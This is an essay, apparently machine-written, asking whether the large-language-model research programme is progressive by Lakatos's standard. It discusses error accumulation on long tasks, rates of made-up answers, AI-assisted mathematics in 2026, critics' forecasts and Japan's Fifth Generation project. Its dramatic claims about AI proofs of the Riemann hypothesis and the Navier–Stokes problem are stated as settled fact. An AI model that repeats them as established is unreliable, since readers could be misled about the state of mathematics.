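Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

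One reason was that the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted into the record of earlier answers, the worse the models did afterwards. Larger models were no better in this respect. However, earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Reaching 2,100 steps requires an error rate of about one in 3,000. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy can let a model complete tasks ten times as long, which helps explain how time horizons can grow so fast while scores on short tests hardly change.

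A single success on a long task does not show that a model has stopped making errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a successful 196-step calculation of MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, in which the steps depended on one another. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a run of that length 82% of the time.

### Whether agents have a half-life

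The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of a constant failure rate to METR's data. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, then its chance of success is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of T and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T was 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR had measured.

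In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people, which would mean that people do better than the models on very long tasks.

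But Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. For example, if half of the tasks had a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half had one of five hours (invented numbers), the average success rate would be 50% at one hour, 39% at two and 29% at four. A single half-life of one hour would give 50%, 25% and 6%. The failure rate in the mixture seems to fall with time, although it is constant in every task.

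Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't show that failure rates fall within a task. Repeated runs can help because they show how much the tasks differ. If a model succeeds half the time on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used such figures to reanalyse METR's data.

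No model's failure rate clearly fell as tasks got longer. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested that it rose, but in the newer data this depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The result also rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as the mix of difficulty being the same at every length. A rising rate could mean that mistakes build up, or that long tasks are harder per minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops the second explanation by treating length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess.

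*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it varied the length of otherwise similar tasks. Across its 10,664 runs, a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the models were nearly perfect up to some length, and then their success rate dropped sharply. So Ord's first idea seems a good approximation for many repetitive tasks, but a poor basis for predicting 99% reliability on mixed tasks.

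Realistic tasks also contain difficulties that repetitive ones don't. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of ordinary computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks lasting under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those lasting about two and a half hours. The models did worst when they had to infer or keep track of something that the instructions didn't mention. But later models waste less effort. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that in the first 40 steps of long software reconstruction runs, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's.

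### Made-up facts

Language models often answer a question with an invented fact when they could have said that they didn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this on hard factual questions that they fail to answer correctly. Its reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these rates:

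| Model | Guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives two reasons for such guesses. The first is that some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn in pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

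The second reason is how people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores, on average, a tenth of a point more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

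The wide spread fits the second reason better. All four models are large, recent and pretrained on huge amounts of text, so training choices are much more likely than a limit of the method to explain why one stays at 59% while another gets down to 4%.

The comparison has a weakness because a model could reach 0% by never answering. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 60 (invented scores). The first makes about 24 errors and the second about two, but the second leaves about 58 questions unanswered. Reducing guesses to 4% therefore doesn't supply the missing facts, which takes more knowledge or a search tool.

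Kalai worked at OpenAI, and a year later OpenAI's model had the highest rate in the table. So a company can understand the cause of an error and still leave much of it in place, perhaps because its users and the usual tests reward attempting an answer.

### Controlling a simulated body

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model that learned mostly from text, but far from reliable. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 71%, or wider if episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

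One round of results can't show whether the 39 failures are ordinary errors that might become less common with the next model, or whether fixing them might require something models don't learn from text, such as a sense of balance. To find out, somebody would have to sort the failures by cause now and count each group again with later models.

### Which errors were of a new kind

Three of these errors met the definition, if the method is pretraining on ever more text with ever larger models:

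| Error | Remedy | How long it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to reverse a learned fact | Training in both directions | Two months, from September to November 2023 |
| Failing at ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Training to reason, and more computing per answer | About four years, from 2020 to 2024 |
| Making more mistakes after earlier ones | Training to reason | No time, because reasoning models came out a year before the report |

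The two-month figure is generous because it runs only from the first report to the first successful fix in a research model. AI companies rarely reveal whether their own models learn facts in both directions.

Errors caused by altered wording never showed a lasting limit, because the losses in accuracy were already shrinking from one model to the next. Failures on long puzzles didn't show one either, since most of the collapse came from small errors adding up. Made-up facts are harder to classify. A model that has only been through pretraining will probably always invent some rare facts, but later training can teach it to decline to answer. The models that solved ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 differed from their predecessors in size, training and memory all at once, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether scaling up the earlier approach would have been enough.

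These verdicts depend on how one describes the method, as they did for Go. If one had defined it in 2020 as "transformers trained by gradient descent", none of the three errors would count as a limit, because every remedy fit that description. Under the definition "predicting the next word of ordinary text", the method failed at least twice, and the field worked around each failure.

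## Large language models since 2020: is the programme progressive?

Lakatos's test depends just as much on how one describes the method, because anyone applying it must first say which claims form the hard core.

### Where to draw the line around the core

For language models, the best candidate for the hard core is the claim that general learning methods keep improving with scale and will beat hand-built knowledge. This draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers who built in their own knowledge of the subject made progress at first, but eventually lost to those who relied on search and learning and used faster computers.

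The protective belt is then everything companies have changed since 2020, including the details of the transformer, training on human ratings, written-out reasoning, and tools such as web search. The core is still testable, because it would count against the core if more computation stopped helping or if a system built mainly from hand-written knowledge overtook the learned ones.

Other people would define the programme's hard core differently. In 2020 some enthusiasts thought that predicting the next word of enough text would be sufficient for general intelligence. If that was the core, the companies gave it up in 2024, when they turned to reinforcement learning. A much broader core, such as the claim that neural networks can achieve general intelligence, would cover most proposed alternatives to language models and leave the programme with almost no rivals. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor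 in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that ideas about intelligence form a hard core at all, and treats them as different ways of looking at the same systems.

Sutton himself isn't sure that language models follow his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from what people have written, which he regards as another way of building in human knowledge.

### Forecast losses and unplanned abilities

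OpenAI made one of the programme's best-documented predictions while it was training GPT-4 in 2022. Its researchers forecast the model's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the forecast was very close. The researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and were nearly right on all but the easiest group.

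A lot of money depended on these forecasts, but Lakatos would give them little credit. Loss had followed such curves for years, and the forecasts only extended the pattern. OpenAI also published its forecast together with the result, so outsiders have to take its word that the forecast came first.

GPT-3 is a better example. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that a much larger model would be much better at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They trained one with 175 billion parameters, and it was. Although nobody had designed it to do arithmetic, it got 80% of three-digit additions right, while a model about a thirteenth of the size got fewer than 10%.

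A success counts as novel in Zahar's sense if nobody devised the programme's core to produce it. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on translation, so the transformer's later successes at programming and at controlling a simulated robot count for more than another gain in translation would. Success at a task counts for less once companies train models specifically for it, as they now do for programming and mathematics.

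### The mathematics of 2026

| Date | Result | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Resolution of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points one unit apart | An OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, about inverting systems of polynomials | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | Proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" (the Navier–Stokes problem) | 10,000 OpenAI agents |
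| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | An OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude |

The October manuscripts are the most useful for judging the method because OpenAI gave the model a large set of problems and the number of failures is known. Mowshowitz reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or advanced about 9% of them, a high rate for unsolved problems. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

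The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Computer scientists had proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis. OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

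The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these all lie within half a unit of a particular line, and Riemann thought they lay exactly on it. By October AI had proved a weaker version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had lowered the limit from half a unit to 3/8 before the full proof.

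Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Community members had confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

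### Who had predicted it

Lakatos gives credit for predictions, so it matters who expected these results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest to predicting them. He said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports this remark and adds that the press later named Navier–Stokes as the likely candidate. OpenAI announced its solution about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. He named the wrong company and hedged with "might", but his forecast was specific and most people thought it unlikely.

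In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, which was much too low. Kevin Weil, who led the company's science team, made a bolder forecast that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. He was right about mathematics, but his forecast is too vague to score.

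Outsiders mostly expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. Some of that caution came from the small print, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. Eighteen people answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and in August 2025 their median date was August 2035. In November 2025 the same forecasting site showed a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in answer to a question from isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

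Few people expected the Riemann proof, even after Navier–Stokes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but proved something else about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, published in Scientific American three months before the proof, said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

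These low odds show that the result was improbable given what people knew before, which meets one of Lakatos's two requirements. It does not meet the other, because nobody in the programme had publicly predicted it. The proof therefore counts as a welcome surprise, while Navier–Stokes is close to a confirmed prediction.

The Riemann proof has at least prompted a new prediction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including AI research. If the methods don't succeed in other checkable fields within a few years, that will count against the programme.

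### The critics' case

Yann LeCun, whose networks read cheques in the 1990s, thinks language models learn from the wrong material, and in 2024 he supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if each eye sends about 10 million bytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A large language model trained on 10^13 tokens has taken in about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. LeCun argued that such models therefore lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat uses to plan. The calculation overstates the difference, because most of what an eye sees in one second repeats the second before, and blind children also learn to reason well.

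François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Enough data and practice can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task, so success at the task is weak evidence of intelligence. This is a good reason to distrust benchmark records. It applies less well to GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 because the model used so few moves, although it needed far more training beforehand than a person does.

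Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models have no real goal and don't learn from what happens to them. He said they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of his bitter lesson.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-time critic of deep learning, responded to the Riemann proof two days after its release. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have produced it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. The proof would fill about 250,000 pages, and nobody had yet drawn any general lesson from it.

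Marcus seems right about this proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. But Marcus would be wrong to extend the point to the rest of the year's mathematics, since OpenAI's model solved many of the October problems from a single prompt.

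A stronger objection is that people had posed all these problems in advance. TIME reported in 2025 that Hassabis has a higher standard for general intelligence, which is that a system should be able to think of an important new hypothesis as well as prove an old one, or arrive at general relativity from what Einstein knew. None of the results in the table meets that standard.

Many researchers shared these doubts, at least until recently. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield general intelligence. Most respondents were academics, and reasoning models were only about six months old when the report appeared.

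The answer also depends on what "current approaches" means. If it means pretraining, the companies have in effect agreed with the majority by adding so much else to it. The AAAI survey doesn't conflict with the more optimistic answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, because the Institute asked about the field rather than about a method.

### Whether the additions are patches

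Critics often describe reinforcement learning, tools and proof checkers as patches on a method that had stopped working. One can test this charge by looking for what each change did beyond removing the failure that prompted it.

Training on human feedback passes this test. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, so that it would follow instructions. Almost all the examples were in English, but the model also became better at following instructions in other languages and at answering questions about computer code.

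Reinforcement learning on checkable problems did considerably more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its score on a mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%. It also began to write longer reasoning and to go back over its own steps, which DeepSeek had not rewarded directly. OpenAI had seen steady gains from more of this training, which the core would also lead one to expect. This looks like a progressive change.

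Tool use is harder to judge. Nguyen points out that a language model with tools inherits their reliability, so its correctness depends on using them properly. A model that sends its sums to a calculator has not learned arithmetic. But one general tool, such as a program that runs code, is useful for thousands of tasks, and the model learns for itself when to use it, whereas the Cyc project had to add knowledge by hand for each new subject.

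Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the proof checker Lean played a major role both in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and in a rival project by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Lean can't come up with a proof, so the discovery still comes from the model and the people guiding it. But Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs symbolic components as well as neural networks, and he has a fair claim to be right on this point, because people wrote Lean's rules by hand and nobody could trust 17 million lines of proof without it.

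Memory is probably the best example of a patch. Language models stop learning when their training ends, so companies let them keep notes or give them records of earlier work. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quotes Hassabis as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Notes help with long tasks, but a new employee who could only take notes and never got better with practice would be of limited use.

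### The critics' own record

The critics' predictions deserve the same treatment as the programme's:

| Critic and date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text alone will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors multiply with every word, so long answers inevitably go wrong | Failed for reasoning models, which often correct themselves |
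| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Failed for mathematics and programming |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Larger models alone will not cure made-up facts | Held |
| Marcus, mid-2022 | In 2029 AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Not yet due, but in serious doubt |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Larger models alone will not solve ARC-AGI-1 | Held, since the solution took training to reason |
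| Chollet, December 2024 | The model o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Held |
| Sutton, September 2025 | Systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | Open |

Claude's formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, in August 2026, casts doubt on Marcus's prediction about proofs. Anthropic says Claude worked largely autonomously for eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the goal. Marcus's prediction was about "arbitrary proofs" and this is only one theorem, but it is among the hardest anyone could have picked.

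The critics have been most accurate when predicting that a larger model of the same kind would not fix a particular fault. Their claims that language models would never do something have been the least accurate, because the companies kept changing the models. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about machine translation.

### Engineering success and scientific understanding

As engineering, the programme is clearly progressive. Its main additions produced abilities beyond those intended, each generation of models keeps nearly all the abilities of the last, and at least a few risky forecasts have come true. Its forecasts of particular results have been poor, but mostly because they were too low. This verdict applies much better to tasks with checkable answers than to the broad goal. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle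 to plan a wedding.

As an account of intelligence, the programme has made much less progress. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, finds few theories of deep learning that predict anything far outside the conditions in which they were developed. The best exceptions are the scaling laws and some theories of very wide networks, the latter of which correctly predict how the best learning rate changes with a model's size. None of these predicts which abilities a model will have, and no general theory predicts when a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

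Language models are also weak evidence about how people think. A child of ten has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading models train on more than ten trillion, or 100,000 times as many. Their success does show that a system can learn grammar without built-in rules of language, which some linguists had doubted, but it can't show that children learn grammar the same way.

The scientific side of the programme is better described as immature than as degenerating, because few people in it have made testable predictions about minds. Newell and Simon claimed much more for symbolic AI, so more of what they said could be proved wrong.

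### World models and hybrids

No rival has yet explained the successes of language models and gone on to predict more, as Lakatos would require of a replacement.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict what happens next in the physical world. His designs predict a summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, so they can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. The best evidence for the approach is V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Language models learn far less about movement from so few robot recordings. But V-JEPA 2 can't write a program or prove a theorem, so it explains none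 of language models' main successes. It is also a neural network that improves with scale, so it challenges the programme's protective belt more than its hard core.

Hybrids with symbolic reasoning are a more direct challenge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains an ARC puzzle. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That matches the best contest scores of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 32% on the contest's own puzzles.

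OpenAI's GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, so AlexNot doesn't undermine the claim that learning with more computation eventually works best. But AlexNot's low cost is still a success that scaling alone would not have led anyone to expect. Case and Danger want to add symbolic parts to neural systems, like the proof checkers already in use, rather than return the field to purely symbolic AI.

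The modest results of rival approaches are weak evidence against them, because so few people work on them. Koch and Peterson call modern AI research a "monoculture" and argue that deep learning grew at the expense of other approaches, and that benchmarks gave researchers little reason to explore them. In 2005, when neural networks were the neglected approach, their results also looked modest.

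## How far the tests can be trusted

Nobody seems to have measured how often failed programmes had earlier passed any of the three tests. The evidence for the tests comes from a handful of well-known cases, and people usually pick such cases already knowing how they ended.

### Which cases people remember

Researchers eventually reached the goal, or came close, in chess, Go, translation and speech recognition. These cases show what success looks like in its early years, but not whether failure looks different. The failures people remember are mostly those that collapsed in public, and they may have done worse on the tests than programmes that faded quietly.

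Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 programmes succeed and 90 fail, and that historians write about all the successes but only the ten most dramatic failures. Eight of the successes passed some test, and so did two of those ten failures, so successes seem to pass four times as often. But if 40 of the other 80 failures also passed, the pass rate among all failures is 47%, and successes pass only 1.7 times as often. A pass would then raise a 20% probability of success to 30%, rather than the 50% suggested by the cases historians wrote about.

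People also misremember the forecasts themselves. In a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) examined past AI forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. Anyone who knows only the famous quotations will think the field was more overconfident than it was.

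### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project is useful to add to the sample because it made steady technical progress for a decade and still fell far short of its original aim. The government launched it in 1982 to build computers that would run many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines) quotes the chairman of the project's main committee, who wrote that the intelligence of these systems would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being". *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives a more precise engineering target, a prototype with 1,000 processors making between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or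 about $417 million.

The engineering went well. Single-processor speed quadrupled every three years, and ICOT, the institute that ran the project, reports that its theorem prover ran 220 times faster with 256 processors. Judged by how speed grew with the number of processors, the project would clearly have passed the test for smooth returns.

The FGCS project could also count as a success by Lakatos's standard. Most computer scientists thought that logic languages were too slow and were unsuitable for writing an operating system. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, describes how the team wrote most of an operating system in a logic language and reached 100 million inferences a second.

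Inferences per second measure only how fast a machine reasons from the facts and rules it already has. The machines still lacked common sense, and faster reasoning could not provide it. The test of remaining errors would therefore have been the most likely to give a warning if anyone had applied it to the broad goal.

The project also failed to win over the computer industry. Shapiro (1992), whose own work had influenced the project's programming language, had hoped it would prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior, but he concluded that its applications had shown only that the approach was practical. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, say that the industry had been moving from specialised to general-purpose hardware since 1985 and that ICOT was not flexible enough to follow. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone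 who wanted it, according to a *New York Times* story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. A two-year follow-on project moved the software to ordinary computers, but the approach never recovered. Computers can now hold conversations, as the planners had hoped, but they use neural networks to do it.

Other stalled programmes belong in the sample. American companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium in Austin, where Cyc began. The same newspaper story mentions Japan's analogue high-definition television, which was reaching the market after two decades of work just as engineers were turning to digital. It also mentions Real World Computing, the government's next big computer project, which few people outside the field now remember. A fair sample would need many more of these little-remembered cases.

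### Standards chosen afterwards

Reviewers disagreed about whether the Fifth Generation project had failed. Bibel, a German computer scientist who had followed it sympathetically from the start, called checking its results against the plan published in 1981 "the accountant's way" and thought it rather meaningless for basic research. He asked instead how the project had changed the world, and judged it an "outstanding success", though he admitted that its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, says most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

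Even the target of 1,000 processors turned out to be ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted a critic who complained that the machine had only 64. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* counts about 1,000 "in total", but these were spread over more than one machine, and one of the largest had 512.

Hindsight affects the tests in a similar way, because people usually name the kinds of error and the hard core after they know what happened. An observer in 2005 could have listed "deep networks don't learn" as one kind of error. Today we can easily split it into bad starting weights, unsuitable units and slow computers, because people have since fixed those problems. General learning and scale look like a better hard core for language models than next-word prediction partly because people now choose the hard core knowing which ideas survived.

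The dated verdicts on neural networks are also vulnerable, since they rely on a student's 1991 diploma thesis that became famous because of later events.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to read old forecasts without hindsight. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the proposal was a careful plan, broken into sensible parts, written by some of the best-qualified people alive. They thought it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, though it looks absurd now.

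### When three passes count as one

Suppose the odds of success start at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and each test passed doubles them. If the tests are independent, three passes raise the odds to 8 to 4, a 67% chance. But if all three passes reflect the same fact, the second and third add nothing, and the odds rise only to 2 to 4, a 33% chance.

The tests are independent if, among programmes that will succeed, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely, and the same holds among programmes that will fail. This is unlikely to be true of real programmes, where one result can count towards several tests. In 2010, for example, an experiment on handwritten digits by Cireşan and colleagues supported two favourable verdicts, because error fell as the networks grew and the same runs showed that deep networks could learn after all. For language models, reinforcement learning on checkable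 problems probably helped to lengthen time horizons, solved the first ARC-AGI test and counts as one of the programme's best additions.

Most real cases probably lie between the two extremes. To find out what a second pass adds, one has to look only at programmes that passed the first test. If 90% of the eventual successes among them also pass the second, and 75% of the eventual failures, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the third does the same, three passes give odds of 0.72 to 1, or 42%. (These figures are invented too.)

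Unfavourable results on different tests can also share a cause. Slow computers kept deep networks from learning well in 2005 and also left the programme with few new results. Using different data for each test helps, but it can't remove this kind of dependence.

### Systems that work only when complete

All three tests assume that a method on its way to success will show some sign of it. Ben Goertzel, who leads the AI project OpenCog, has argued that general intelligence may be an exception. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine a system that needs ten components. With all ten it matches a human, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. A team that finished one component a year would have almost nothing to show after six years.

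They also assume that for any particular task, some simpler, specialised program will beat the unfinished system, partly because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If they are right, every intermediate test favours the specialised programs, and all three tests would reject a project that was going to succeed. The unfinished system's performance curve would be nearly flat, its errors would not shrink as the team added more work, and it would produce few confirmed predictions.

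Goertzel and Wigmore's argument is coherent, and some systems do behave this way, as the code-breaking machine did. But the argument can only explain a lack of results. It gives no reason for optimism, because it applies equally well to projects that will never work. If projects that will succeed and projects that never will both show no progress for years, the lack of progress is no evidence either way. If one such project in a hundred would ever work, the probability of success is still 1% after ten years without results.

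They say they would welcome a good test. In the comments below the post, Goertzel concedes that researchers can measure progress within an approach if they already trust its principles. He also predicts that most general systems will do very badly on a wide range of tasks not announced in advance until they reach a critical level of completeness, then improve suddenly. This prediction would be a good test of his view if it came with a list of components and a date. OpenCog has not publicly shown such a jump in the fifteen years since.

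Language models are some evidence against Goertzel's view. When a commenter suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, Goertzel doubted that it could measure the stages between small tweaks and a humanlike mind. But compressing text well requires predicting it well, and language models gained a wide range of abilities as their predictions steadily improved. They also matched or beat specialised translation programs while still far from complete general intelligence. Goertzel could reply that language models are not partly built general intelligences, and nobody can refute that until someone builds a complete one.

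Goertzel's complaint about measurement is still current. Burnell and Kelly write in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) that researchers lack good tools for evaluating general intelligence. Google DeepMind, where they work, proposes to compare AI systems with people across a list of mental abilities. If Goertzel is right about components, a system could compare poorly until shortly before full success.

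### What reviews of past forecasts found

Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Experts' dates were about as widely scattered as everyone else's, and more than a third of all the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Muehlhauser used 65 forecasts from a collection derived from the same search, so the two reviews are not independent. About 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI researchers, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one writer in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from these forecasts. He also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of general intelligence.

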